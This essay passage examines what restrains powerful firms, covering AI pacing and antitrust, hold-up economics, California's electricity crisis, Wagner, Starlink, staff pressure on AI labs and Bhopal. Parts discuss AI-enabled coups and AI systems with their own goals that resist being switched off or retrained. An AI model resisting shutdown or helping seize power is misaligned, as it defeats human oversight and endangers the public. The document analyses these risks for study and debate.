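An industry that can punish careless members may also be able to punish members that cut prices. The economist Tyler Cowen made this argument in 1992 about the private protection agencies that some libertarians imagine would sell policing and compete for customers in a society without a state. To avoid fighting whenever their customers quarrel, the agencies would agree to send disputes to arbitrators. Cowen argued that they would need a network strong enough to punish an agency that refused arbitration. But a network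 with that power could also shut out new competitors and keep prices high, and would end up resembling the government it had replaced.

David Friedman, an economist who favours such a society, replied in 1994 that the agencies would not need an industry-wide network. Each pair could sign its own arbitration agreement, and would honour it because both wanted to keep avoiding fights. Two agencies with such an agreement could not stop a third from offering lower prices. On this view, a cartel is much harder to organise than peace between two agencies, because every member of a cartel can gain by secretly undercutting the others.

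David Friedman's reply works best when each firm wants to keep the agreement as long as the others do. This is sometimes true of pacing. When the danger is high enough, a firm keeps pacing because it doesn't want to restart the race, and nobody has to organise a boycott. But firms can also keep prices high this way, since each knows that one price cut would lead to more. This is easiest when there are few firms and they can see what the others are doing. Frontier AI has few leading firms, and the evaluators who would make pacing easier could also make collusion easier if they told each company when its rivals planned to release new products.

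The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had enough influence to help force out the heads of a large utility. A similar body for AI would be more of a threat to customers, because AI developers set their own prices, while public regulators set most utilities' prices in the 1980s. An AI company that no longer has to rush out a better model can charge more for its old one.

Critics of pacing think this is part of its appeal. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was in the lead when Amodei called for a slower race. Under the model's pacing strategy, the leader lets the follower catch up. An agreement that instead froze every company in its current position, or kept new ones out, would protect the leader's profits without being necessary for safety.

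On 18 September four customers filed a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*, against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which would violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrict competition. The customers say the slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable. They seek an injunction and three times their losses, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

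The complaint, which contains no leaked emails, treats Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as an acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief said that its joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun some weeks earlier. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew about the legal risk and went ahead. Stan notes that the complaint does not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

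A company's own decision to slow down is not an agreement, so Anthropic's six-week delay should be fairly safe legally if the company decided on it alone. But pacing works better when companies announce their intentions and respond to one another, and the plaintiffs are using such exchanges as evidence. Companies could avoid the risk by saying less, but then each would know less about whether the others had slowed down.

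A good motive may not be a sufficient defence. In 1978, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that the society couldn't justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself was unsafe. An AI company that defended a joint slowdown by saying that racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. A narrower agreement, such as one to share test methods, would be easier to defend because companies could still compete to improve their products.

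AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, and the Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and antitrust exemptions. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, but they also suggest a way to structure safety talks between the companies. A company could sincerely want binding rules and also want to coordinate until Congress passes them. But an exemption is valuable to a company whether or not it is sincere, so asking for one reveals little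 about its motives.

Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption, and many wanted guidance from the authorities instead. Companies can already describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge it. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests. The department could use a letter to approve shared evaluators, for instance, on condition that they never pass on prices or release dates and that any new developer can use them. Customers could still sue, however.

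One of the Chamber's experts prefers regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers have shown they won't put safety first on their own. A legal speed limit would also avoid much of the antitrust problem, because obeying a law doesn't amount to an agreement between companies. The plaintiffs in the Buist case say they don't object to AI companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

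## Mutual dependence and the deliberate use of power

Companies that coordinate their pace are mostly trying to avoid accidents. Coercion is a different problem because the company expects to gain from the harm. For example, an electricity company whose plants were running safely could still threaten to cut off a city's power in January unless it received a large payment.

Electricity companies almost never hold their customers to ransom. One explanation is that a company and the city it supplies are mutually dependent, meaning that each needs what the other supplies and would lose by breaking with it. The company needs the city as much as the city needs it, because it has to sell its power to somebody next year. It also relies on its staff, its gas supplier and the banks that renew its loans. Any of them might abandon a company that held its customers to ransom.

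Robin Hanson adds in his Quillette essay that a group strong enough to seize other people's property still has reason to fear doing so, because a first seizure might make later ones easier and the group might then become a target itself. He doesn't expect this fear to prevent every betrayal, but in a 2023 post on Overcoming Bias he argues that humanity could live with the occasional coup if each AI venture were only a small part of the world economy.

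### Hostages and hold-up

In his Nobel prize lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), Oliver Williamson traced this kind of dependence to investments that lose much of their value if a relationship ends. Suppose a company builds an aluminium smelter next to a power plant. The smelter is worth $300 million with cheap power from that plant and $100 million without it. Before building, the company could choose among several sites and power suppliers. Afterwards it has only one supplier, which can raise its price until the smelter is worth barely more than $100 million to its owner.

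Economists call this hold-up. The power supplier can take up to $200 million because it needs the smelter less than the smelter needs it. If the supplier could easily sell the power to someone else, it would lose almost nothing by walking away.

The smelter's owner might therefore ask for a "hostage", something the supplier would lose if the relationship ended. For example, the supplier could pay for a power line that is worth $200 million while the smelter runs and nothing if it closes. Williamson mentions an older version from Mesopotamia around 1750 BC, where a ruler who signed a treaty would declare a curse that would fall on him if he broke it, such as "may someone else rule my country".

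In *Credible Commitments* (1983), Williamson pointed out that irreversible investments can support threats as well as promises. One reader, in an online note on the paper, rejected its argument because the parties will do whatever suits them when the time comes. They will, but a good hostage (something a party loses if it breaks its promise) changes what suits them. The objection has more force against the side that is supposed to do the punishing, because a city that would freeze without its power company, for example, can't credibly threaten to leave it.

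Firms can also escape hold-up by buying the supplier. Boeing paid another company to make the specialised fuselage of its 787 airliner, ran into costly delays and later took over the plant.

These ideas lead to a short rule. A firm has no financial reason to turn on its partner if

G < w × (v − s) / r

Here G is the one-off gain from doing so, v is the yearly profit from the relationship, and s is the yearly profit the firm could make from a substitute. The chance that the partner would leave is w, and r is the rate at which the firm discounts future profits.

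Suppose an electricity company earns $100 million a year from a city and discounts the future at 10% a year, so the relationship is worth $1 billion. If the city would certainly leave after being held to ransom and nobody else would buy the power, the company won't demand a ransom of $500 million. If it could earn $60 million a year from other buyers, it would lose only $400 million, so the ransom would be profitable. The ransom would also be profitable if the city had only a 40% chance of finding another supplier, or if the company was going to close its plant next year.

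Dependence on the city restrains the company, but the city's need for power makes the ransom more tempting. A desperate city will pay more, which raises G, and is less able to leave, which lowers w. The two are safe from each other only if each needs the other, expects a valuable future together and has no good substitute.

This rule leaves out courts, prison and conscience, and makes people look more calculating than they usually are. Williamson thinks most people keep their word most of the time without working out whether doing so benefits them, and that cooperation tends to fail when something unusual raises the stakes. Years of good behaviour in ordinary conditions are therefore weak evidence of what a firm would do if betrayal became extremely profitable.

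### How power companies exploited California

A handful of electricity sellers had an opportunity like this in California in 2000. The state's three big utilities had recently sold most of their gas-fired power plants to five companies from other states. New state market rules required the utilities to buy power for their ordinary customers on daily and hourly markets. Households paid a frozen price, so they had no reason to use less when the wholesale price rose. Nobody could store much electricity, so on a hot afternoon the utilities had to buy from whoever was selling.

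Joskow and Kahn (2002) found in *A Quantitative Analysis of Pricing Behavior In California's Wholesale Electricity Market* that California's wholesale electricity prices in summer 2000 were nearly 500% higher than in the same months of the previous two years. Some of the increase had legitimate causes: natural gas and pollution permits had become more expensive, demand had risen, and neighbouring states had less power to spare.

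In *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market*, Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak (2002) tried to separate these causes from the sellers' conduct. They used technical data on each plant, fuel prices and simulated breakdowns to estimate what the price would have been each hour if every plant had sold power whenever the price covered its running costs. They then compared this estimate with the actual price. In August 2000, for instance, the actual price averaged $166 per megawatt-hour, while the estimated cost of the most expensive power needed was $76.

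Spending on wholesale power rose from $2.04 billion in the summer of 1999 to $8.98 billion in the summer of 2000. Borenstein and colleagues attributed 59% of the increase, or about $4.1 billion, to market power, meaning sellers' ability to push the price above the competitive level. They estimated that buyers overpaid by $5.55 billion over the 29 months studied, with a standard error of $1.19 billion. Their method counts every departure from a competitive price, so some of the excess may reflect confusion or bad judgment. But they found almost no overcharging between December and April, when power was plentiful. A general mistake about the plants' costs would probably have appeared in those months too.

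They also found that the sellers' behaviour hadn't changed much since 1999, once they allowed for how badly buyers needed the plants. The companies had been willing to raise prices all along, but by 2000 the state couldn't manage without them. In the late summer of that year, total demand was only 6% higher than a year earlier, but imports had fallen by almost half, so California's own gas-fired plants had to supply about three-quarters more power.

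Joskow and Kahn looked for signs that the sellers were holding back power. They picked 96 hours in June 2000 when the price was high enough for nearly every gas-fired plant to make money, and compared what each company produced in southern California with what its plants could produce.

| Owner | Capacity (megawatts) | Average output (megawatts) | Capacity not used |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES/Williams | 3,967 | 2,735 | 31% |
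| Duke | 717 | 675 | 6% |
| Dynegy | 2,834 | 1,492 | 47% |
| Reliant | 3,790 | 2,492 | 34% |

In total, about 3,900 megawatts went unused. The grid operator's need for standby plants could explain at most about 1,300 of these, leaving nearly 2,600 unexplained. Joskow and Kahn estimated that removing 1,000 megawatts at times of high demand could raise the cost of the last plant needed by more than half. A seller could therefore earn more by switching off one plant and collecting a higher price for the output of its others.

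Duke ran its plants at almost full capacity that afternoon, although it needed the utilities no more than its rivals did. It had apparently sold about 90% of its output in advance, so withholding supply to raise the price would have earned it very little, and G was close to zero.

This evidence calls for some caution because Duke is a single company, and Southern California Edison, one of the utilities that had to pay the high prices, commissioned the research. Breakdowns could also account for part of the gap. When Joskow and Kahn counted only plants already running in a given hour, the gap in June fell to about 1,800 megawatts, and the need for standby plants could explain all the smaller gap in August. But a company that wants to withhold power can also report a breakdown, so this test may miss some deliberate withholding.

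Prices rose further that winter. Joskow (2001) reported in *California's Electricity Crisis* that they averaged over $300 per megawatt-hour in the first four months of 2001, ten times their level in 1998 and 1999. Pacific Gas & Electric went bankrupt in April. The state had to buy power itself, and the economist James Sweeney calculated that it signed contracts costing more than $40 billion for electricity likely to be worth about $20 billion.

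The crisis brought six days of rolling blackouts and cost California as much as $45 billion, according to a study described in *Energy Crisis Costly For State*. The sellers were only partly responsible. The study, published by the Public Policy Institute of California (2003), also blamed a shortage of power plants, poor market design and mistakes by regulators.

The risk of losing customers did little to restrain the sellers, because the utilities had no other suppliers. Price caps restrained them more, and Joskow and Kahn thought prices would have been much higher without the caps already in force. On 19 June 2001, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered plants to run and capped prices across the region, according to its chronology. Prices were back to normal by September, though conservation and cheaper gas probably helped.

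The sellers eventually paid for some of what they had done, but the prospect of paying years later hadn't stopped them. Reliant agreed to a $512 million settlement, and settlements from the crisis came to more than $6.3 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reliant Resolves Claims Linked to Energy Crisis*. FERC told Congress that this total includes claims from across the West and from the first half of 2001. The $5.55 billion estimate covers only California and ends in October 2000, so comparing the two figures doesn't show whether the sellers gave back all their gains.

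### Wagner's mutiny

The Californian sellers depended too little on their buyers to be restrained by them. The Wagner Group, a Russian private military company, depended on the Russian state for nearly everything but still rebelled against it. President Vladimir Putin later said that the government had fully funded Wagner, paying it more than 86 billion roubles (about $1 billion) in the year to May 2023.

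For a while the state needed Wagner too, especially in the battle for the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut. That battle ended in May, and in June the Defence Ministry told all volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended the group's independence. Wagner's leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, refused. On 23 June he began a mutiny, demanding the removal of the defence minister and the chief of the general staff. His men took over a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and sent a column towards Moscow, shooting down several aircraft on the way and killing at least 13 Russian servicemen.

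The timing fits the rule. In the spring Prigozhin had a profitable relationship with the state to protect. By late June he expected to lose it within days whether or not he rebelled, so the future profits that might have restrained him had nearly disappeared. A government that plans to end its dependence on a dangerous contractor may be safest if it either makes sure beforehand that the contractor can't fight back or leaves it something worth keeping.

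Prigozhin called off the march after about a day, in a deal that the president of Belarus helped to arrange. Wagner had somewhere between 8,000 and 25,000 men in the mutiny, no large army unit had joined them, and they had no obvious way to supply themselves once they reached Moscow. Their dependence on the state may have shortened the mutiny, though it did not prevent it. The prospect of losing a battle may also have shortened it, and it is hard to tell these motives apart. Two months later Prigozhin died in a plane crash that many people believe was an assassination.

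Wagner is an imperfect example of a private firm, since the state had armed it and used it as a branch of its own forces. But most firms depend on their governments less than Wagner did, so its case is still a reason not to rely on a company's need for public money to restrain it.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink is a satellite internet service owned by SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls. Ukraine's army came to rely on it soon after Russia's invasion in February 2022, including for sending messages between units and steering drones. That September, Ukraine asked SpaceX to extend coverage to Russian-occupied Crimea so that sea drones could attack Russia's fleet there. Musk refused. He wrote that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war", and later said that American sanctions barred service in Crimea without the government's approval.

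Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had also ordered his engineers to cut coverage in parts of Ukraine during a counteroffensive the same month. SpaceX disputed this. There is no good evidence that Musk wanted money or power in return for coverage in either case, so neither clearly counts as coercive use. Wanting to avoid escalating a war is a respectable reason to refuse a request. But the owner of one company was able to decide where another country's army could communicate, and an owner with worse motives could have used the same control to make demands.

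Musk knew how much Ukraine depended on him. In March 2025 he wrote that Ukraine's "entire front line would collapse" if he turned Starlink off, but added that he would never do so. Poland was paying for many of Ukraine's terminals, and its foreign minister suggested that it might look for another supplier. Musk replied that "there is no substitute for Starlink".

By the rule, Ukraine had little power over SpaceX, because it needed the service urgently and the fees for it were a small part of the company's income. The United States had much more power, because it was one of SpaceX's biggest customers for rocket launches and satellites and the company needed American licences to operate. In 2023 the Pentagon began paying for some of Ukraine's service, which put a customer that SpaceX could not easily do without on Ukraine's side.

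SpaceX's dependence on the American government protects Ukraine only while Washington wants to protect it. Reuters also reported in 2025 that American officials had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink during talks over Ukraine's minerals. Musk denied this. If the report is right, that dependence could have let the government use SpaceX's power to make its own threat.

### What AI companies still need

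A frontier AI developer currently depends on many other companies and people. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips that train and run AI models, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Many developers also rent computing power from cloud companies, which buy large amounts of electricity. Developers raise money from investors, hire scarce researchers and sell to users.

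These partners could restrain a developer at different speeds. A cloud or electricity company could stop its models within minutes. Researchers could walk out within days, and most subscribers could leave within a month or so. A chipmaker's refusal to sell would work much more slowly, because the developer's existing chips would keep running for years. A lender that refuses new money can stop a data centre planned for next year but can't stop an attack this week.

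The leading developers also have a lot to lose. Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion in a single quarter would be at risk if customers came to see the company as a threat, because they can buy similar models from other suppliers. A frontier developer that tried to extort a large customer today would probably lose far more than it gained. The rule gives less reason to expect restraint from a company that is far ahead of everyone else. If its AI could seize control of rival companies or a government, G would be larger than any future profits from ordinary business.

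Partners also have to notice what a developer is doing and be willing to give up profits to stop it. A cloud company can see how much computing power a customer uses, but it may not know what the customer's models are doing with it. A chipmaker that earns much of its income from a few AI companies will be reluctant to cut one off over a suspicion, just as California's utilities needed their sellers too much to refuse them.

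Developers can also reduce their dependence on suppliers. Boeing bought the plant that made its fuselages because relying on it was risky, and an AI company has the same reason to design its own chips, build its own data centres and generate its own electricity. Google already designs its own AI chips and owns its cloud. It is sensible for a company to protect itself against suppliers that might exploit its dependence, but each step leaves fewer outsiders able to stop it.

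Customers may become more vulnerable at the same time. A hospital that builds its records and staffing around one model may find it slow and expensive to change, and its supplier could then raise prices as the electricity sellers did. Contracts like Duke's might partly protect the hospital. If it buys several years of service at a fixed price, the supplier gains little by threatening to withhold service unless it is paid more. The contract wouldn't help against an owner who wanted political influence instead of more money.

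In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that power had become concentrated in AI companies "almost overnight, almost by accident", and that this made him at least somewhat uncomfortable (Angelo 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*).

### The check that comes from staff

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff showed how much power workers can have over an AI company. On a Friday, the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By Monday, most of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and stepped down, and the number of signatures eventually passed 700. Altman was back within the week, and most of the board left.

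The staff won because Microsoft had offered all of them jobs, while OpenAI could not have replaced nearly its whole workforce. It also mattered that they acted together. Adam Brown's notes on a paper by the economists Avner Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast describe a similar problem in medieval trade. A ruler could rob one foreign merchant and still trade with the others, so merchants had little reason to trust his promises of safety. Once they formed guilds that could withdraw everybody's trade at once, he had good reason to keep those promises. One researcher who resigns from an AI company is like the lone merchant, because the company can carry on with the rest of its staff.

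The OpenAI letter is evidence that staff have power, but it is weaker evidence that they will use it to protect the public. The board they defeated was supposed to hold the company to its mission of benefiting humanity. Many employees also had money at stake, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

An earlier protest at Google came closer to the restraint people hope for. In 2018, about 4,000 employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew its contract. Other companies took over the work, so the protest restrained Google more than it restrained the Pentagon.

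This check could disappear if AI does the staff's work. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year and would earn only $2 billion if most of its employees left. Their threat to leave puts $8 billion a year at risk. If AI systems could do most of their jobs, the company might still earn $9.5 billion without them, and the threat would put only $0.5 billion at risk. In the rule, s would then be almost equal to v.

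Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made a broader version of this argument in their 2025 paper *AI-Enabled Coups*. People who seize power have always needed others to carry out their orders, and soldiers and officials sometimes refuse. AI systems loyal to one leader could carry out those orders without refusing. A company with few human employees would also have fewer people to notice a plot or tell a reporter about it.

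One reply is that humans will still have important work to do. In an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect more and more of people's jobs to consist of controlling AI. If so, employees could keep considerable power, because they could stop the work by refusing to supervise the systems. But a company might need far fewer supervisors than it once needed researchers. A leader who wanted to abuse the systems could choose supervisors for their loyalty, which would be much harder with a staff of thousands.

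Another reply is that a developer that replaces its own programmers still depends on its suppliers' workers, such as those at chip factories and power plants. Their physical work will probably be harder to automate than programming, so suppliers should keep their power over the developer for longer than its staff do. This reply is strong for a company that needs new chips every year to stay ahead, but weaker for one that already has enough computing power to do what it wants, or whose suppliers don't find out what it is doing in time to respond.

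Customers might also take over some of the staff's role. As long as a developer relies on sales to the public, millions of people can hurt it by leaving, but they would need rivals to switch to and a reason to leave together. They also have less power if the company can make money by using its best models itself, for example to trade shares or invent drugs.

In the Quillette essay, Hanson separates people who own AIs, or things AIs need, such as hardware, energy and land, from everyone else. If AI becomes much more valuable, he expects the owners' share of the world's wealth to grow and everyone else's to shrink. His analysis suggests that chipmakers and landowners would then keep some power, because they could withhold something an AI company needs. Most people, who live by selling their labour, might have nothing to withhold.

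### Trading with AI systems themselves

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, apply the same reasoning to AIs that have goals of their own and are at least as capable as people. Current law would treat these AIs as their makers' property. If such an AI wanted something its makers didn't, the makers would have good reason to switch it off or retrain it, and it would have good reason to resist. Each side might then do best by disabling the other first, even though both would be better off at peace.

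Salib and Goldstein propose giving these AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue. A contract in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other would be useless, because nobody would be left to enforce it. But small contracts would be enforceable, such as one in which people supply computing power in return for a cure for a disease. After many such deals, each side would expect to gain more from future trade than from attacking.

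This gives both sides a future worth protecting, but only if humans have something AIs want. Salib and Goldstein think humans may have this for a long time, because even an AI that is better at every task could gain by leaving some to people and concentrating on more valuable ones.

In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (AXRP), Assadi offers a version of the argument that doesn't depend on human labour. He works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. He compares humans to the people of Alaska, whose property is worth roughly a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could overpower Alaskans and take it, but then each state would worry about being next. Similarly, AIs that owned property might leave humans' property alone to keep their own secure.

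The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that AIs could distinguish those who still do useful work from those who don't, and then take what humans own without threatening one another. Assadi replied that an AI that is useful now may later become obsolete, so it would not want a rule that allows others to rob the obsolete. This reply assumes that each AI expects newer systems to replace it. Filan suggested that an AI might be much easier to upgrade than a human brain, and an AI that expected to stay useful through upgrades would have little to fear from such a rule.

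## How much of the restraint came from the state

The contracts and property rights that Salib and Goldstein want for AIs would be worth little without courts to enforce them, and much of what restrains private firms also depends on courts. Hanson relies on both law and competition, and in the passage that Marginal Revolution quoted, he adds that firms only rarely cheat customers or pollute. Chemical and energy companies have faced law and competition at once, as well as inspectors and the police, so their good record doesn't show how much of their restraint came from the market.

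The plant's cooling system costs $4 million a year. Suppose that installing it saves the owner $1.5 million a year in sales lost to worried customers, $3 million in expected court damages, and $2 million in expected fines and closures by inspectors. The total saving is $6.5 million, so the owner installs it. The owner would still install it without pressure from customers (a saving of $5 million) or inspectors ($4.5 million), but not without the threat of court damages ($3.5 million). With pressure from customers alone, the saving would be $1.5 million, and the owner would not install it. Someone who saw only that the system had been installed could credit customers, courts or inspectors.

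Courts are also part of the state. A judge orders the damages, and officials can seize the firm's property if it refuses to pay. So an economist who prefers liability to regulation is mostly choosing between two kinds of government action. Market losses, too, often begin with state action. California suspended Cruise's permits before General Motors gave up on Cruise's driverless taxis, and DuPont's neighbours needed a court to make the company hand over its documents.

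Observers can also credit the state with restraint that comes from market incentives. Reactor owners lose money whenever a reactor is idle, so they would do some of their maintenance even without inspectors.

Separating these causes requires a case where only one of them changes. The Texas insurance rule and the Bestfoods ruling came close to changing only liability. Union Carbide's two pesticide plants, in India and West Virginia, seem at first to offer a similar test of a whole legal system.

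### One company, two plants

Union Carbide made methyl isocyanate (MIC), a highly toxic liquid used to make pesticides, at Institute, West Virginia, and at a plant of similar design in Bhopal. On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a storage tank at Bhopal and set off a runaway reaction. More than 40 tons of gas escaped over the city.

Several safeguards should have limited the leak. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005) reports that the plant had drained the coolant from the tank's refrigeration unit to use it elsewhere. The scrubber, which neutralises escaping gas, had been off for three weeks, and the flare had been out of action for three months. The last defence, a water curtain, was corroded and too small for a leak of that size, according to the National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012).

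Broughton says safety at Bhopal was far below the standard at the plant in Institute, West Virginia. The local government knew about some of the problems but was reluctant to burden a struggling company that employed so many people. The national government owned 22% of the Indian subsidiary that ran the Bhopal plant, so it also had a reason to be lenient.

This suggests that a stronger state kept Institute safer. But American inspectors were not very strict either. Early in 1985 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) reported that Institute met federal standards and that its backup systems would prevent a large MIC leak, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Firms Linked to Methyl Isocyanate Fined*. Union Carbide had also shut the MIC unit for several months after Bhopal and added $5 million of safety equipment.

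That August, another unit at Institute leaked 4,000 pounds of other chemicals. The leak sent 136 people to hospital but killed nobody, according to the National Academies' *Industrial Production and Use of MIC at Bayer CropScience*. OSHA fined the company $4,400 for the leak, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986).

OSHA then began inspecting the whole plant. In April 1986 it alleged 221 violations and proposed a penalty of $1,377,700, the largest in the agency's history. The *Statement by the U.S. Department of Labor Secretary William E. Brock* accused Union Carbide of making workers without respirators sniff the air for deadly gas after an alarm. The company eventually paid $408,500 to settle these charges and others at a second plant (Associated Press, *Union Carbide to Pay $408,500 Fine to Settle Health, Safety Violations*, 1987). Broughton puts the company's value and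 insurance in 1984 at $10 billion, so the fine was about 0.004% of what it could have paid.

Fines that small can't explain why Institute was safer, but the courts might. Broughton cites an estimate that Union Carbide would have owed more than that $10 billion if Bhopal's victims had received what American courts were awarding to people with asbestos disease. The company paid $470 million. On those figures, a precaution that cut the yearly chance of such a disaster by 0.1 percentage points was worth $10 million a year to the company in West Virginia and $470,000 in Bhopal. Managers couldn't have known the exact sums in advance, but the company fought to have the case heard in India.

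The plants differed in other ways, though. Bhopal was running at a quarter of its capacity because Indian farmers couldn't afford pesticides, and its managers had orders to close it and find a buyer. The airlines Rose studied had more accidents when profits were low, and Hausman warned that owners have less reason to be careful with a plant that is about to close. Competition had also made the site more dangerous by pushing the subsidiary to produce its own MIC instead of importing small amounts.

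Institute may also have avoided a similar disaster by luck. *Rethinking Bhopal*, an analysis on a campaign website, describes a company safety survey from September 1984, three months before the disaster, which warned that cooling water could leak into an MIC tank at Institute and start a runaway reaction. Large German and Japanese companies refused to store MIC in big tanks, according to *The export of hazardous industries in 2015*. The comparison shows that one company will run similar plants to very different standards. It fits the idea that weak courts and inspectors were part of the reason, but it doesn't show how large a part they played.

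### What the victims of Bhopal received

The death toll is still disputed. Broughton gives about 3,800 immediate deaths, but also cites estimates of up to 10,000 in the first few days and another 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the next two decades. The settlement was based on about 3,000 deaths and 50,000 minor injuries. The Indian government later raised its death count to 5,295, according to the Supreme Court of India's *Union of India v. Union Carbide Corporation* (2023), and counted about 528,000 minor injuries.

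India had sued Union Carbide for about $3.3 billion and settled for 14% of that in 1989. India's Supreme Court approved the deal for two practical reasons. Victims needed money quickly, and Union Carbide's assets in India came to only about a billion rupees, well under $100 million at the time. To collect more, India would have had to ask American courts to enforce the judgment, and the company could have objected that Indian law was stricter than American law. Union Carbide's shares rose 7% on news of the settlement. By 2003, the family of someone who had died had received $2,200 on average.

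In 1991 India's Supreme Court said the government should make up any shortfall in compensation and buy medical insurance for people who might fall ill later. The government never bought the insurance. When it asked for more money from Union Carbide decades later, the court refused and called the failure to buy insurance "gross negligence". In this case the state did badly as inspector, as the victims' lawyer and as their insurer, and it had barred the victims from bringing their own claims.

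The Bhopal disaster led to changes in American law. Congress passed an act in 1986 that made companies tell their neighbours about hazardous chemicals, and in 1990 it ordered the safety rules that now require plants to estimate how far their worst release could travel. The good safety record of the 12,000 American sites that file those estimates therefore comes largely from a period of tighter regulation. But industry also acted. Chemical engineers set up a centre for process safety in 1985, soon after the launch of Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary safety programme. DuPont, which had bought methyl isocyanate, the chemical that leaked at Bhopal, from a plant in Institute, West Virginia, found a way to use it up almost as soon as it was made and no longer had to store it. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the improvement after Bhopal, or of the good safety record, came from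 regulation and how much came from industry.

The Institute plant kept storing large amounts of MIC under later owners. In 2008 an explosion in a part of the plant that also held an MIC tank killed two workers. Bayer, which by then owned the plant, announced big cuts in storage the next year. In 2011, neighbours persuaded a court to stop Bayer from restarting MIC production until federal agencies had inspected the plant, and Bayer gave up on the chemical. But Bayer had already planned to stop in the middle of 2012 because the products made with MIC were no longer profitable, so the court seems to have brought its exit forward by only about a year.

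### What an inspection changes

California once chose some of its safety inspections by lottery. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected firms in dangerous industries with 409 similar firms. Random selection gives much better evidence about what an inspector adds, because inspectors usually visit workplaces that have just had an accident. Those workplaces tend to have more injuries than others, and the number often falls again even without an inspection.

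Levine (2012) explained the results to a congressional committee in testimony with the same title. Injuries fell by 9.4% after an inspection and their cost fell by 26%, and the improvement appeared to last at least five years. The researchers used insurance claims because inspectors often make firms keep better injury logs, which can make a safer workplace look more dangerous. Incomplete logs were a real concern, since OSHA had accused Union Carbide of leaving 128 injuries off its logs at Institute.

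The inspections did no visible harm to business. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The inspections had no measurable effect on employment, payroll or sales either. But the estimated effect on sales ranged from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%, so the inspections could still have had a fairly serious cost.

Levine also estimates that each inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years, counting $2 to $5 of indirect costs, such as lost production, for each dollar of insurance claims. If he is even roughly right, these firms had been passing up precautions that would have paid for themselves. That would suggest self-interest is not enough, because managers may not look for savings until someone forces them to. But the ratio of indirect costs to claims comes from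 a survey of executives, and the study checked for repair costs only indirectly, through the firms' finances.

The word "randomized" in the title is also slightly too strong. The researchers didn't have a list of the firms that entered the lottery but weren't selected, so they built a comparison group from firms of the same industry, region and size. For this reason, the U.S. Department of Labor's review of the study rated its evidence as moderate.

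The same three researchers later ran a true randomised study of a federal programme. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which funded the study, covers 13,251 of the country's more dangerous workplaces. Being chosen for inspection cut a workplace's serious injuries by 3%. If inspections did nothing, there would be a 7% probability of seeing an effect that large by chance. The 3% figure probably slightly understates the effect of an inspection, because inspectors reached only about 80% of the chosen workplaces and also visited 24% of the others within three years. Each inspection cost the government about $3,400 and prevented an estimated 0.8 serious injuries, or roughly $4,250 per injury prevented.

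An effect of 3% or 9% is only part of the state's share of the restraint. The studies measure what one more visit adds, since the firms in the comparison groups lived under the same laws, paid into the same compulsory insurance for injured workers and knew that an inspector might come. The studies also concern ordinary injuries to a firm's own workers, who can complain or quit. A visit might protect outsiders more, because they can't protect themselves in these ways, or less, if the danger is too rare for an inspector to recognise.

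### How PG&E burned down a town

Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E) was subject to nearly every kind of state control proposed for dangerous firms. California set its prices and supervised its safety. The state's courts also make electricity companies pay for property that their equipment burns, even if the companies were careful, though claims for deaths and injuries normally require proof of fault. PG&E was also on criminal probation over a 2010 gas pipeline explosion that killed eight people, for which regulators had penalised it $1.6 billion.

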